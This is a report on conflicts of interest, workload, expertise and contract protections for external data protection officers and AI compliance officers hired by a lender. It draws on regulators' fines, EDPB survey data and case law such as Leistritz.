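Two lists cover most of the known decisions on DPO conflicts. CEDPO's *DPO Watchdog*, compiled by a federation of DPO associations, covers decisions up to December 2022. Mondaq's *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR* covers decisions from 2024 and 2025. The table adds decisions on a Belgian bank, from ComplyCloud's *Bank fined due to a conflict of interest regarding its DPO*, and a Polish medical company, from the EDPB's *Polish SA*. Some of the fines may have changed on appeal.

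| Organisation | The DPO's other role or position | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus, Belgium | Head of compliance, risk management and internal audit | €50,000 |
| Bank, Belgium | Head of operational risk management, among other posts | €75,000, partly for another breach |
| Company, Luxembourg | Head of compliance and money laundering reporting officer | None listed |
| E-commerce subsidiary, Berlin | Managing director of two companies in the group | €525,000 |
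| Public body, Italy | Several other key posts | €6,000 |
| Covid-19 testing laboratory, Austria | Managing director | €5,000 |
| Company, Croatia | Procurator, with power to act for the company | €12,000 |
| Business information publisher, Croatia | Director | €40,000, partly for another breach |
| Asper Biogene, Estonia | Member of the management board | €5,000 out of a fine of €85,000 |
| Toyota Bank, Poland | Placed under the IT security director | €132,000, partly for another breach |
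| Specer, Poland | Chairman | €2,700 |
| Telenor, Norway | Conflicting duties and no direct line to senior management | NOK 4 million |

None of the 12 cases involves an independent contractor. Eleven appear to involve a DPO inside the organisation, and in the twelfth, the Berlin case, the DPO came from elsewhere in the group. The list is incomplete because authorities do not publish every decision, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If outsiders made up 30 per cent of DPOs, roughly their share in the EDPB survey, and authorities were as likely to act against them as against employees, the probability of finding no contractor among 12 cases would be about 1.4 per cent.

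One explanation is that outsiders have fewer conflicts. Most of the DPOs in the table were senior managers, and a contractor who does not run part of the client's business cannot have that conflict. After an Italian decision declared a conflicted appointment void, datenschutz notizen's *DPO independence is not optional* argued that outsourcing is "often the most legally sound" option. The blog belongs to a consultancy group that offers external DPOs, but its argument is reasonable for conflicts that come from a management job.

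Another explanation is that regulators see outsiders' conflicts less often. A manager's position appears on the organisation chart and often in the company register, so an authority can notice the conflict while investigating something else. Specer reported to the Polish authority that it had given a patient someone else's documents, and its report showed that the chairman was also the DPO. The Belgian bank's case began with a customer's request to correct his data. A contractor's commission from a software supplier would not appear in a breach report, and even the client might not know about it.

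The Garante's findings support this second explanation. Its inspectors found many conflicts with IT suppliers when they looked at how public bodies used external DPOs, and the authority dealt with these conflicts in general guidance. Both explanations are probably partly true. Hiring an outsider removes the conflicts that come from a management job, but it can introduce commercial ones that are harder to find. The lender should therefore spend less time checking a bidder's job titles and more time checking who pays the bidder and for what.

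Two of the cases are particularly relevant to AI officers. At Proximus, a telecoms company, the data protection officer also headed departments whose job was to control risk. A&L Goodbody's *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO's conflicting company roles* explains that the Belgian data protection authority still found a conflict, because the head of a department cannot independently supervise that department's use of data. The authority gave Proximus three months to fix this.

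Specer argued that there was no conflict because its chairman was already responsible for protecting patients' records, so both roles had the same aim. The Polish authority, UODO, called this an incorrect reading of the GDPR. AI vendors may similarly argue that their product and their oversight both serve compliance, but an officer who has a reason to overlook the product's faults still has a conflict of interest.

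### Applying the test to AI providers

No regulator seems to have ruled on a conflict involving an AI officer. The X-FAB test directly applies only to DPOs, but the lender can write the same standard into its tender. The lender can start by asking whether the officer would have to criticise a choice the bidder made or a product the bidder profits from.

#### A consultant who chose or configured the system

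Suppose the lender's AI officer is a consultant who helped it set the credit score below which it rejects applicants. A year after that work, the consultant finds that the cut-off turns away many people who would have repaid their loans. Reporting the problem means admitting a mistake to a client, so the consultant may be tempted to blame the data or the loan officers.

The EDPS sees the same danger in DPOs who once had operational responsibility for a use of personal data, and in IT staff who assess systems they designed. It does not set a period after which the conflict ends. The consultant could reasonably review the lender's other systems, but someone else should review the credit model as long as the consultant's choices still affect how it works.

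An officer who gives no advice before a purchase will often arrive too late to be useful. The officer can say that any CV-ranking tool must keep usable logs and point out where each product under consideration falls short, but management has to make the choice itself. If the officer ranks the products and the board approves the top one without discussion, the officer has in effect chosen it.

In April 2025 the Garante fined AMAT, a company owned by the city of Milan, €9,000 over traffic cameras that used AI and captured pedestrians and cyclists without effectively anonymising them. DLA Piper's *Personal data anonymization and the risk of the DPO being an executor* (2025) draws a similar lesson from this decision, that a DPO should monitor such a project and leave others to carry it out.

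#### A reseller of the model

A reseller has a direct financial reason to keep the product in use. For example, if the lender pays €80,000 a year for its credit model and the reseller keeps 15 per cent, the reseller would lose €12,000 a year if it persuaded the lender to stop using the model. The reseller may also have duties as a distributor under the AI Act, and would then be responsible on the supplier's side for a system it reviews for the customer. This resembles the case of the DPO who served both controller and processor.

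The reseller should not oversee the product it sells, even if it discloses the conflict, because the lender would have to discount every favourable report without knowing by how much. A smaller referral fee creates the same incentive, so the lender should insist that the bidder give up the fee before the contract starts.

#### A seller of compliance software

Some firms that provide a compliance officer also sell software that keeps the lender's list of AI systems and produces the required documents. This conflict is milder, because the software does not decide who gets a loan. But the officer must still judge whether the list is complete, and may be slow to report that the firm's own tool missed a system. The officer also has a reason to recommend more of the software than the lender needs.

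The lender can manage this conflict if it buys the software separately, can export its records and asks someone outside the firm to check the list once a year. If it cannot drop the software without losing the officer, it should look for another bidder.

### Whether the DPO can also be the AI officer

A provider may offer one person for both jobs. The case for this is fairly strong at a company of the lender's size. The DPO already has to monitor the credit model and the CV-ranking tool. The EDPS expects DPOs in EU institutions to take part whenever an AI system processes personal data, and to understand how a generative system works throughout its life. If two people held the jobs, loan officers might have to answer the same questions twice, and each of the two might assume that the other had checked the model. The CJEU has also confirmed that DPOs may have other duties.

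The argument against a DPO also serving as AI officer is that the two roles can conflict. An AI officer who writes the AI strategy, selects systems or approves new uses helps determine the purposes and means of processing, which a DPO may not do. The Proximus decision suggests that calling the job "compliance" would not remove this conflict. The EDPS even sees a possible conflict when a DPO in a compliance team has to assess checks they designed. A DPO who designs the lender's bias tests as its AI officer could be in the same position if those tests use personal data.

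The two jobs can also conflict. An AI officer may want to collect data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the credit model treats ethnic groups differently. The DPO has to ask whether the lender needs such sensitive data, how long it should keep them and who may see them. One person can weigh both concerns, but if two people held the jobs, an argument between them might expose a weak justification.

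The EDPB has not settled the question, although it wants its revised guidelines to take account of the new roles some DPOs now have under EU digital laws. Until those guidelines are issued, conflicts in the combined role still have to be judged case by case.

It is defensible for one person to be both AI officer and DPO if the AI officer only advises, monitors and reports, and someone else designs any test or process that the DPO must later assess. It is not defensible if the AI officer runs the AI programme. The lender wants help with bias testing, so it should appoint two people. They can come from the same firm, but each must be free to disagree with the other in writing. Using two of the firm's employees does not solve the problem if the firm has a conflict, for example because it resells the credit model.

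### Questions for a bidder

The GDPR makes the client responsible for preventing a DPO's conflicts of interest, and the authorities in the table fined the organisations that had appointed the DPOs. Before choosing a provider, the lender should therefore ask written questions about both the firm and the named person who will do the work. The bidder in the example below, a consultancy with a small legal department, is invented, as are all of its answers.

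| Question | The bidder's answer | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|
| Have you helped us choose, configure or test any AI system? | Yes, a colleague advised on the CV-ranking tool last year. | Have someone outside the firm review that tool. |
| Do you receive commission, referral fees or discounts from an AI supplier? | Yes, 10 per cent from the supplier of the customer-service agent. | Require the firm to end the arrangement before it starts work. |
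| Do you act for any of our suppliers as DPO, adviser or representative? | Yes, as DPO for the supplier of the credit model. | Reject the bid unless the firm gives up one of the two clients. |
| Would you represent us in a dispute about AI or personal data? | Yes, through the legal department. | Use a different law firm. |
| Do you sell compliance software? | Yes, a tool that lists AI systems. | Keep the list in the lender's own records. |
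| Which decisions would the officer make? | The officer would approve new uses of AI. | Change "approve" to "advise on" and name the manager who decides. |
| Does the named officer hold a post or shares in our company or a supplier? | No. | Obtain a signed statement and check the company register. |
| Who takes over if the officer has a conflict? | A colleague. | Accept this for a personal conflict, but name an outside substitute for a conflict that affects the firm. |

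The tie to the credit model's supplier is the most serious problem. The officer would have to check whether the supplier has tested the model properly and told its customers about known faults, while the officer's own firm advised the supplier on its duties. If the bidder won't drop the supplier as a client, the lender should choose another firm, even if this one is cheaper. The earlier work on the CV-ranking tool is less serious, because it affects only one system and the lender can pay somebody else to review it.

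A named substitute matters because conflicts can appear mid-project. The EDPS recommends that institutions decide in advance when a DPO must step aside and appoint a deputy who can take over with the same guarantees of independence. The lender's substitute could be a specialist from another firm who agrees to a day rate and would rarely be needed.

The lender can check some of the answers itself. Its invoices will show what the bidder has sold it before, and suppliers often list their resellers and partners on their websites. The lender can also ask each supplier whether it pays the bidder. A supplier might refuse to answer, but a bidder who knows the lender will ask has more reason to be honest.

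The lender needs to ask the same questions again every year and before each new AI purchase, because a firm with no connection to the lender's current suppliers may have one to the next supplier.

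## Checking that the officer has enough time and expertise

A provider with no conflicts of interest can still be too busy to do the job. Several supervisory authorities told the EDPB that external DPOs with many clients may have too little time for each one. The EDPB advises organisations that an external DPO needs enough time for each client, and that organisations may have to check how many clients the DPO has.

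The most specific account in the EDPB's national reports comes from Slovenia's data protection authority, which had heard from practitioners that some external DPOs serve a hundred clients or more and provide only a basic service. Many of these clients are small public bodies that appointed a DPO because the law required it, and they do not ask for anything better. This informal feedback does not show how common the practice is, but it suggests that the practice can last because it saves the provider time and the client money, and neither complains. A lender that hires an AI officer mainly to reassure its regulator could end up with the same arrangement.

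### What a client count can show

DPOs outside commercial providers can also serve many organisations. The Italian authority found a business group in which 53 subsidiaries had appointed the same DPO. The City of Copenhagen (Københavns Kommune) reports that its DPO function also served 146 independent institutions in 2024.

These numbers do not prove neglect. The Copenhagen institutions all have operating agreements with the city, so they may have similar records and problems, and one set of procedures could work for many of them. Forty unrelated companies with different AI systems would need far more individual attention.

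In their national reports, the French, Italian, Polish and Portuguese authorities set neither a maximum number of clients nor a minimum number of hours, so the client has to decide whether a DPO has taken on too many. Poland's authority expects the organisation to judge, before it appoints a DPO, whether that person will be available and have enough time, given the organisation's size and how it uses data. Cyprus's authority wants firms with many clients to assign one person to each client. According to the Garante's guidance for public bodies, Italian inspectors checked in 2019 and 2020 how many DPO appointments individual firms had accumulated.

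### In-house officers are short of time too

In the EDPB survey, the median national share of DPOs who worked full time was 45.8 per cent, and the median share who served several organisations was 34 per cent. The EDPB notes that many organisations hire an in-house DPO part time or give the DPO other work.

About 83 per cent of respondents in Croatia said the DPO role was an addition to the person's main job, and 31 per cent said the DPO could spend less than 5 per cent of working time on it. For 18 per cent, this came to less than one day a month. Some of these organisations may not need much more of the DPO's time, since 86 per cent of the DPOs received no more than ten questions a month from colleagues. But colleagues may ask few questions because they hardly know the DPO.

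Public bodies seem to be worse off than companies. In Belgium, 61.3 per cent of public-sector respondents called the DPO's resources insufficient, compared with 33.3 per cent in the private sector. Austria's authority examined 11 banks, the respondents most like the lender, and found no significant problems, but the banks supplied the answers themselves. In Portugal, where only DPOs answered, anonymously, 47 per cent of those in the private sector said they lacked resources.

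Many DPOs also have nobody to cover for them. The GDPR does not require a deputy, and 83.5 per cent of Croatian respondents and 53 per cent of those in Cyprus had not appointed one. Croatia's authority has audited organisations that could not answer its questions promptly because the DPO was away.

Training varies just as much. Across countries, the median share of DPOs who received more than 32 hours of training a year was 24.7 per cent, and the median share who received none was 4.3 per cent. The share with none was 11.5 per cent in Portugal and almost 17 per cent in Croatia. Liechtenstein's authority recommends at least two days a year, which would be a low minimum for an AI officer. In January 2024 the EDPB warned that five new EU digital laws, including the AI Act, might by themselves require more study time than many DPOs receive.

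These figures, like the survey's figures on conflicts of interest, do not separate outsiders from employees. The French authority found that DPOs shared by several organisations lacked time more often, but it examined only 15 organisations, and some full-time DPOs with a team also lacked time. The lender should therefore compare a bidder with the employee who would otherwise do the work and may have only a few hours a week for it.

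### What an outside firm can add

A firm with several specialists can solve some of these problems. If the officer falls ill during an incident, a colleague can take over, whereas the lender's compliance team of three may have nobody to spare. The firm may also employ a lawyer, a statistician and a security specialist, though the lender wouldn't have enough work to keep any of them busy all year.

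A deputy is useful only if they know the client. Ciclosi and Massacci (2022) point out in *The Data Protection Officer, an ubiquitous role nobody really knows* that a DPO has to know who is responsible for each use of personal data and how the organisation works with outside companies. A deputy who has never seen the lender's systems might spend the first day of an incident finding out who can switch off the customer-service agent. The lender should ask for a named deputy who takes part in at least one review of each system a year.

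An outside officer's contract can also end before a replacement starts. When an Italian public body's contract with an external DPO expires, the Garante requires it to appoint a qualified employee until the next DPO starts. No such rule covers AI officers, but the lender could give the interim role to the employee who knows the systems and follows up the officer's findings.

Experience with other clients is probably the best reason to hire an outsider. The French authority found that companies sometimes had to choose between an expert in data protection and an expert in their own industry, such as aviation. A firm that works for several lenders can develop both kinds of knowledge. An officer who has seen a CV-ranking tool mark down applicants with career breaks at one client will know to test for this at the next, and can do so without revealing the first client's data. But an officer would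 learn little about credit scoring from working for a hundred small schools. The lender should ask how many of the bidder's clients use similar systems, because a large total number of clients may mean only that the officer is busy, not that they have relevant experience.

### The expertise that AI oversight adds

A DPO already needs a mixture of legal, management and security skills. Ciclosi and Massacci reduced more than 90 public cases to 12 typical situations, and several of them resemble the work of an AI officer. In one, an organisation invites bids for a product without asking suppliers to show that it complies with the GDPR. In another, the supplier that won the contract breaks its data protection terms. In a third, an organisation trusts its DPO's mistaken advice about a supplier's contract and remains liable for the result. The lender would also be liable if it relied on an AI officer's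 mistaken advice, so it should test the officer's expertise before it signs.

Experience as a DPO is weak evidence of technical skill. In Slovenia, 803 of 895 respondents said their DPO had experience in data protection and privacy, but only 113 (about 13 per cent) said their DPO had experience managing or developing information systems. Neither figure measures knowledge of AI, which requires at least three further skills.

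The officer needs to know how to test a system and how much a test can prove. Suppose the officer checks a random sample of *n* rejected loan applications from the lender and finds no mistakes. By a common rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 30 files with no mistakes, up to about 10 per cent of all rejections could still be wrong. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the officer would have to check 300 files and find no mistakes. At 20 minutes a file, checking 30 takes 10 hours and checking 300 takes 100 hours. An officer who calls the model accurate after reading 30 files lacks either the time or the expertise to test it properly.

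The officer must also be able to monitor for drift, a decline in a model's performance as the world or its input data change. For example, 4 per cent of borrowers with a certain credit score may default in the model's first year, and 7 per cent two years later after a large local employer closes. The same score now indicates a higher risk, though the model has not changed. Defaults take months to appear, so a good officer would also watch for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a sudden shift in applicants' scores. The officer should also know that the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so a low default rate does not show that the rejections were right.

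The customer-service agent can change more abruptly. If its supplier replaces the underlying language model, the agent may handle the same request differently the next day. The officer could keep a fixed set of 50 test requests, including some for refunds and payment holidays that the agent must refuse, and have the lender run them after every update.

Finally, the officer has to understand supplier contracts well enough to notice what is missing. A contract that promises "regular improvements" but no advance notice of them would make updates very difficult to test.

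Few people are equally good at all of this, so the provider can split the work among its team, as long as the lender knows who will do each part. CVs and certificates help, but the lender would learn more from a short exercise. The lender could give each bidder an invented monthly report on a credit model, with a drift problem hidden in the figures, and ask the named officer to spend an hour on it. A good candidate would find the problem and say what further data they need. The lender may have to pay an independent specialist for a day to prepare the exercise and assess the answers.

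### Calculating the hours

A calculation can show whether a bidder's promises are realistic. Suppose a full-time officer works 1,700 hours a year, of which training takes 80 and sales, travel and administration take 420. That leaves 1,200 hours for clients, or an average of 30 hours each if the officer has 40 clients.

The lender's needs are much greater:

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
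| System reviews | 3 systems × 12 months × 4 hours | 144 |
| Reports to management | 4 reports × 6 hours | 24 |
| Incidents | 2 incidents × 10 hours | 20 |
| Total | | 188 |

This fits the lender's plan to hire an officer for two days a month, or 192 hours a year. But an officer with 40 clients could offer only about a sixth of that time. After writing the four reports, that officer would have six hours left for all three systems and any incidents, and so would have little to put in the reports.

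With 1,200 hours available, the officer can serve six clients like the lender at 188 hours each and have 72 hours left over. If the officer needs another 40 hours to get to know each new client, each will take 228 hours in the first year, and the officer can take on only five.

Even 188 hours do not allow very thorough testing. Each system gets 48 hours a year, which is enough to review a sample of 30 rejected loan applications, but a sample of 300 would take more than twice the time available for the credit model. The lender's own staff could read the files first and pass the doubtful ones to the officer, although they may overlook mistakes they are used to making. Otherwise the lender has to pay for more hours.

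The same calculation shows why the lender should ask how many hours of work the officer has promised, as well as how many clients the officer has. An officer with 24 clients can manage if 20 of them need 20 hours each and four need 188, because the total is 1,152 hours. An officer with only eight clients like the lender, at 188 hours each, has promised 1,504 hours and cannot deliver them.

The price gives a further clue. If an officer costs the firm €150,000 a year, including overheads, each client hour costs €125, and the lender's 188 hours cost €23,500. A bid of €6,000 would pay for 48 hours. The firm might have lower costs or reuse work from other clients, but it should be able to explain the difference. (A firm with only a few large clients has the opposite weakness, because it depends more on each client's fee.)

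The lender should ask each bidder for the total hours the named officer has already promised to other clients, without the clients' names. It should also ask for an annual work plan that gives the hours for each task. The Polish and French authorities recommend such plans for DPOs, partly because the plans show whether the officer has enough resources. If the officer has used up the hours for system reviews by August, the lender can decide whether to buy more hours or drop a task.

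The lender should apply the same test to an in-house officer. An employee who spends half a day a week on AI oversight has about 184 hours over 46 working weeks, almost as many as the lender would buy from outside. The employee would know the lender better, but would probably need more training, and other work could easily fill the half-day. If the lender can't protect that time, the outsider may be the better choice even at a higher cost.

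### When one supplier's fault hits many clients

An officer can have enough hours over the year and still run short in a particular week. The officer's 1,200 client hours come to about 26 a week over 46 working weeks. One incident takes ten hours, so the officer can normally deal with it by postponing a review or two.

Suppose that on a Monday the supplier of the lender's credit model releases an update that misreads applicants' income. Four of the officer's six clients use the model, and each needs to know which decisions may be wrong, whether to suspend the model and whom to notify. Answering those questions urgently for all four would take 40 hours, but the officer has only 26 hours that week for all six clients.

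Such a week would be extremely rare if incidents happened independently. Six clients that each have two incidents a year would together have four or more in the same week about once in 200 years. But clients that share a supplier also share its faults, so one bad update can cause incidents at many of them at once. A provider that estimates its workload from the average number of incidents will badly underestimate this risk.

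The problem is much worse for a compliance officer with 40 clients. If 25 of them use the faulty model, helping them all would take 250 hours, almost ten weeks of the time the officer has for clients. Some clients would wait over two months, while their loan officers either kept using a model that might be wrong or assessed every application by hand.

When several clients have the same problem, the officer also saves time by analysing the fault only once. Suppose this analysis takes six of the ten hours, and each client's own decisions take the other four. Four clients then need 22 hours, which fits into the week. Twenty-five clients still need 106 hours, or about four weeks.

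A larger firm does not automatically have more capacity in such a week. A team of five officers with 30 clients has about 130 hours, but if 20 of those clients use the model, separate investigations would take 200 hours. Sharing the analysis would reduce this to 86. The lender should therefore ask how the firm would organise such a week, as well as how many people it employs.

The lender should also ask the firm how many of its clients use the same suppliers, and in what order it would help them if a fault affected them all. A firm may be tempted to start with the clients that pay most. The lender's own staff should be able to suspend the credit model and list the affected applications before the officer calls back. The lender has also named a substitute from another firm in case of a conflict of interest, and that person could help too if their other clients do not use the same model.

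## Writing a contract that protects independence

A client cannot use an external DPO's contract to remove the guarantees in Article 38 of the GDPR. An external AI officer has only the contract for protection, and an ordinary service contract protects independence badly because its purpose is to make the contractor do what the client wants.

### Instructions, budgets and the wrong kind of contract

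The GDPR bans instructions to a DPO on how to do the job, but a sizeable minority of organisations seem to give them. In the 2023 survey, a median of 13.8 per cent of respondents said that their DPO received such instructions. The share exceeded 20 per cent in eight member states and peaked at about 35 per cent. Most of these respondents were admitting a probable breach, although a few may have counted a simple request for advice as an instruction. One authority told the EDPB that organisations did not fully understand the DPO's role as an independent adviser.

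According to the 2017 guidelines on DPOs from WP29, the EDPB's predecessor, an organisation may not instruct its DPO on what result to achieve, how to investigate a complaint, whether to consult the regulator or how to interpret data protection law. A client hiring an outsider has to describe the service it is buying, and that description can become an instruction. The lender can order a quarterly review of the credit model, but ordering a report that confirms the model is fair would dictate the conclusion.

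A client can also control an officer through the budget. Among DPOs who had a budget, a median of 47 per cent managed it themselves. One authority warned that DPOs who don't manage their own budget struggle to prioritise urgent work and may hold back criticism for fear of cuts. An external officer may have no budget beyond the fee. Every additional test then needs the client's approval, perhaps from the manager whose system the officer wants to test.

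Another authority found an external DPO working under a data processing agreement, the contract the GDPR requires between a controller and a processor. Some organisations probably send one to every supplier that will see personal data, but the authority considered that treating a DPO as a processor could breach the GDPR's rules on independence. Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, while a DPO must not take instructions on how to do the job. Under such an agreement, the lender's DPO might need permission to open the file of a borrower who had complained.

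The usual terms can also cause trouble when the contract ends, because a processor must then delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses. After a dispute, the lender could use this term to take back the files that showed what the dispute was about.

A DPO's contract still needs terms on confidentiality and security, but the parties can write them as the DPO's own duties. If the same firm also hosts software for the client, a separate processing agreement can cover the software alone.

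An AI officer's position is less clear, because an officer who reads loan files for the lender may well count as a processor. The lender should take legal advice on whether it needs a processing agreement. If it does, the agreement should limit the lender's instructions to matters such as storage and security, and state that they do not affect what the officer examines or concludes.

### How far the law protects an outsider from removal

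Article 38(3) bans an organisation from dismissing or penalising a DPO for performing the DPO's tasks. Between 0 and 4.35 per cent of survey respondents, depending on the country, reported that this had happened, though organisations may well have under-reported it.

The main judgment on the ban is the Court of Justice's *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, made an employee its head of legal affairs in January 2018 and its DPO in February. In July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource its legal advice and data protection work. The German courts that first heard the case held the dismissal invalid. Under German law, a company that must have a DPO can end the DPO's employment only for just cause, a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The courts did not consider the reorganisation serious enough.

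Germany's Federal Labour Court (BAG) then asked whether national law could protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that it could, because job security belongs to social policy, where member states may adopt stricter rules. But those rules must not keep in post a DPO who lacks the necessary qualities or does not do the job as the GDPR requires. When the case returned to Germany, the BAG (2022) upheld the German rule as proportionate. It also held that a company that gives ordinary notice cannot later justify the dismissal by showing that it had just cause at the time.

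In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice also held that the GDPR's ban applies equally to employees and to DPOs on service contracts. It covers any decision relating to a DPO's tasks that ends their duties and either puts them at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty. But the stricter German rule that saved the employee's job protects employment contracts, so a contractor who replaced her would have had less protection.

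A regional labour court in Hamm confirmed this difference in October 2022. The claimant was DPO for his employer and for two other companies in the group. His employer ran payroll and personnel administration for about 80 employees. According to Helbing's *German Regional Labor Court of Hamm (LAG Hamm)*, it had appointed him voluntarily, and the special protection applies only where the law requires a DPO. The court said it did not matter whether the other two companies had to appoint one. CEDPO's *DPO Case Law* summarises the ruling as saying that the protection relates to each employment relationship and "exists exclusively for internal data protection officers".

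The court's main holding concerned voluntary appointments, and the claimant was not an independent contractor. Still, the point about internal DPOs was part of the court's reasoning, since the claimant was an outsider to the other two companies. An external DPO in Germany may also be protected by a separate sentence in the German statute, which requires just cause for removing a DPO and does not mention employment. If the company is required to appoint a DPO, an outsider in the post could perhaps rely on that sentence while the contract runs.

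Elsewhere, an organisation may need only a reason unrelated to the DPO's work, which can be easy to find. In December 2020 the University of Liechtenstein barred postdoctoral researchers from holding any other job there. The next month it gave four months' notice to its DPO, Rainer Silbernagl, who also worked there as a researcher. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Written Observations* (2025) record that his conduct was faultless and that the university had not adopted the rule because of him. Liechtenstein's courts disagreed about whether the university needed just cause.

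The EFTA Court (2025), which interprets shared European rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, ruled in December 2025 on when a DPO may be dismissed. According to *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026), by the Polish regulator UODO, the court held that national law may allow dismissal without just cause, provided that the DPO's work is not the reason, or may require just cause within the limits set in *Leistritz*. UODO responded by calling for legislation to protect DPOs in Poland, which has no rules of its own on their dismissal.

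Nothing suggests that the university was punishing its DPO. But an organisation that wanted to punish its DPO could present the removal as a reorganisation, and the DPO would probably have to show that the real reason was different.

| Client's action | Employee whom a German company must appoint as DPO | External DPO | External AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the officer because of a critical report | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful unless the contract forbids it |
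| Removes the officer for an unrelated reason | Unlawful without just cause | Depends on the contract and national law | Depends on the contract |
| Lets a fixed-term contract expire | Rarely an issue in a permanent job | No clear protection | No protection unless the contract provides it |

### When the client lets the contract expire

A client that wants to replace an external officer can let the contract expire without giving a reason. WP29's guidelines oppose unfairly terminating a service contract because of a DPO's work, but they do not mention renewal. They also note that the GDPR does not specify how or when an organisation may replace its DPO.

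An external DPO could argue that a client's refusal to renew the contract was a penalty. The Court of Justice read the ban on dismissal broadly, and WP29 counts indirect penalties such as a delayed promotion. WP29 even counts threats, if the organisation uses them to punish the DPO for doing the job. Declining to renew because of a critical report seems similar. However, no court appears to have accepted this argument for an expired contract, and the DPO would struggle to prove the client's motive.

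A DPO who loses the contract can ask the board for written reasons, send it a final report and complain to the supervisory authority. The authority may investigate, but the DPO is unlikely to get the contract back. A firm that depends on repeat business may also worry that other clients will hear of the complaint. An AI officer can ask for reasons too, but has no equivalent ban on penalties to invoke.

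A longer contract makes this threat less immediate. The most specific advice on length predates the GDPR. The Düsseldorfer Kreis' *Mindestanforderungen an Fachkunde und Unabhängigkeit des Beauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2010), a resolution of the German authorities that supervise private companies, recommends at least four years for an external DPO, but one to two years for a first contract so that the client can find out whether the DPO is suitable. It also requires notice periods, payment terms, releases from liability and documentation duties that allow the DPO to work independently.

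In *Die/der Beauftragte für den Datenschutz*, a guide from the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg, Brink and Storr (2019) consider that organisations can still apply these requirements by analogy under the GDPR. WP29 recommends no particular contract length, but it expects a DPO with a more stable contract to be more independent.

The German advice is weak in recommending a short first contract. If the lender signs for one year and decides on renewal three months before the end, the officer will have written three quarterly reports by then, all with the renewal in mind. With a two-year contract, an officer who finds a serious fault in the first few months has time to show that the warning was right before the lender decides. Two years therefore seems a better minimum, even though the lender would have to keep a mediocre officer for longer.

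### Dependence on the client's fees

Even an officer with a secure contract relies on the client for income. German law limits this dependence for company auditors. Section 319 of the Commercial Code disqualifies an auditor who has earned more than 30 per cent of their professional income from the audited company in each of the past five years and expects to do so again in the current year.

An officer with four equal clients gets 25 per cent of their revenue from each, which would pass the German test, but losing one client could still leave the officer with a loss. If each client pays €45,000 a year and the officer's costs are €150,000, the annual profit is €30,000. If one client leaves and costs stay the same, the officer loses €15,000 a year. An officer with the same costs and 40 clients who each pay €4,500 gets only 2.5 per cent of revenue from each, and would still make €25,500 after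 losing one.

But an officer who draws fees from more clients has less time for each. The table is based on 1,200 client hours a year for each officer, as before, divided equally among clients.

| Provider | Revenue from each client | Hours for each client |
|---|---|---|
| One officer with 4 clients | 25% | 300 |
| One officer with 6 clients | 16.7% | 200 |
| One officer with 40 clients | 2.5% | 30 |
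| Five officers with 30 clients between them | 3.3% | 200 |

A sole practitioner with 40 clients would not depend financially on the lender, but could not give it the 188 hours it needs. A firm of five officers can provide those hours while getting only a small share of its revenue from the lender. However, the lender still accounts for a sixth of the work of the officer who writes its reports. If the firm pays bonuses for renewals or judges its officers by how many clients they keep, that officer may be as reluctant to upset the lender as a sole practitioner would be. The lender should therefore ask how the firm pays its officers.

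#### What happened to other paid assessors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They treat an auditor's independence as a matter of who selects and pays the auditor and whether the auditor has to rotate. They also warn that a company can manipulate a hired consultant's findings if it controls how they are published, and cite the disputed reporting of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA carried out for HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools. The lender could do something similar by quoting one favourable sentence from a critical report on its CV-ranking tool.

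*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) draws a lesson from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient. A company could similarly shop for a compliance officer by letting a strict officer's contract expire and hiring a more lenient one.

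Kalkar and colleagues discuss independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would test whether an AI system meets set requirements. Such a body would deliver a finding on a defined system, whereas an AI officer advises a client throughout the year. The lender therefore needs to adjust the remedies Kalkar and colleagues propose somewhat before using them.

#### Pooled funding

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the assessor and pay for completed stages of the work, whatever the result. Assessors would not earn more for finding more faults, since that would bias them toward reporting faults. They base the model partly on the US body that oversees company auditors, which collects fees under a legal mandate.

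A fund like this would remove most of the financial pressure, but it needs legislation, and no such fund exists for AI officers. Lenders could create a voluntary one. If 18 similar lenders shared three officers through a trade association, each lender would provide 5.6 per cent of the officers' income and get 200 hours of their time a year. No single lender could dismiss an officer. But a lender that disliked the reports could leave, and an association run by its members might prefer officers who caused them no trouble.

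Funding oversight through a trust can make the money harder to withdraw. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta also needs the trustees' consent to end a board member's contract. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. The lender is too small to need a trust, but its contract with the compliance officer can also require a second party's consent for termination.

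#### Appointment by a regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm chooses the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the regulator chooses, the firm cannot pick a lenient reviewer.

Having a regulator choose the compliance officer suits a single investigation into a suspected problem better than a permanent advisory post. Loan officers might stop bringing early doubts to somebody they saw as the regulator's inspector, and a regulator would need many more staff to choose a compliance officer for every company that uses AI. The lender could still ask a body outside its control, such as a professional association, to choose an independent specialist to review the credit model every few years.

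#### Rotation

An officer who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the client, but each new officer has to get to know the lender. If that takes 40 hours, it uses 21 per cent of one year's 188 hours, but only about 5 per cent of the hours in a four-year contract. Frequent changes would also conflict with the German advice to use long contracts.

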